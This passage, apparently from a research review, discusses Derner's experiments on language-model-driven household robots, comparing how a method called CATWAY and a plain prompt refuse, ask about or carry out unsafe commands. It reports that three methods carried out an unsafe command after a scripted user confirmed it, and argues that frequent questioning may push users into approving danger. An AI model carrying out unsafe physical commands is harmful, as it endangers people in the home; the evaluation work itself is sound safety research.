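Derner's results also suggest that refusing matters more for safety than asking. Across the six model set-ups, CATWAY refused in 849 of 852 decisions about unsafe commands and asked in the other three. The plain prompt carried out only one unsafe command, although it also acted on far more of the clear household commands. A difference of one unsafe command is too small to show which is safer. CATWAY had a much lower average loss on the household commands (0.277 against 0.827), but the plain prompt carried out no unsafe household commands, so most of the improvement must have come from ambiguous and infeasible ones.

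Questions can make a robot less safe. In Derner's tests, whenever a method questioned a command that wasn't ambiguous, a scripted person replied, "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." Three of the methods each carried out one unsafe command after that reply. Real users may be more likely to approve something dangerous if the robot questions them all day, because someone who has said yes to thirty questions about mugs and plates will probably say yes to the next one without listening.
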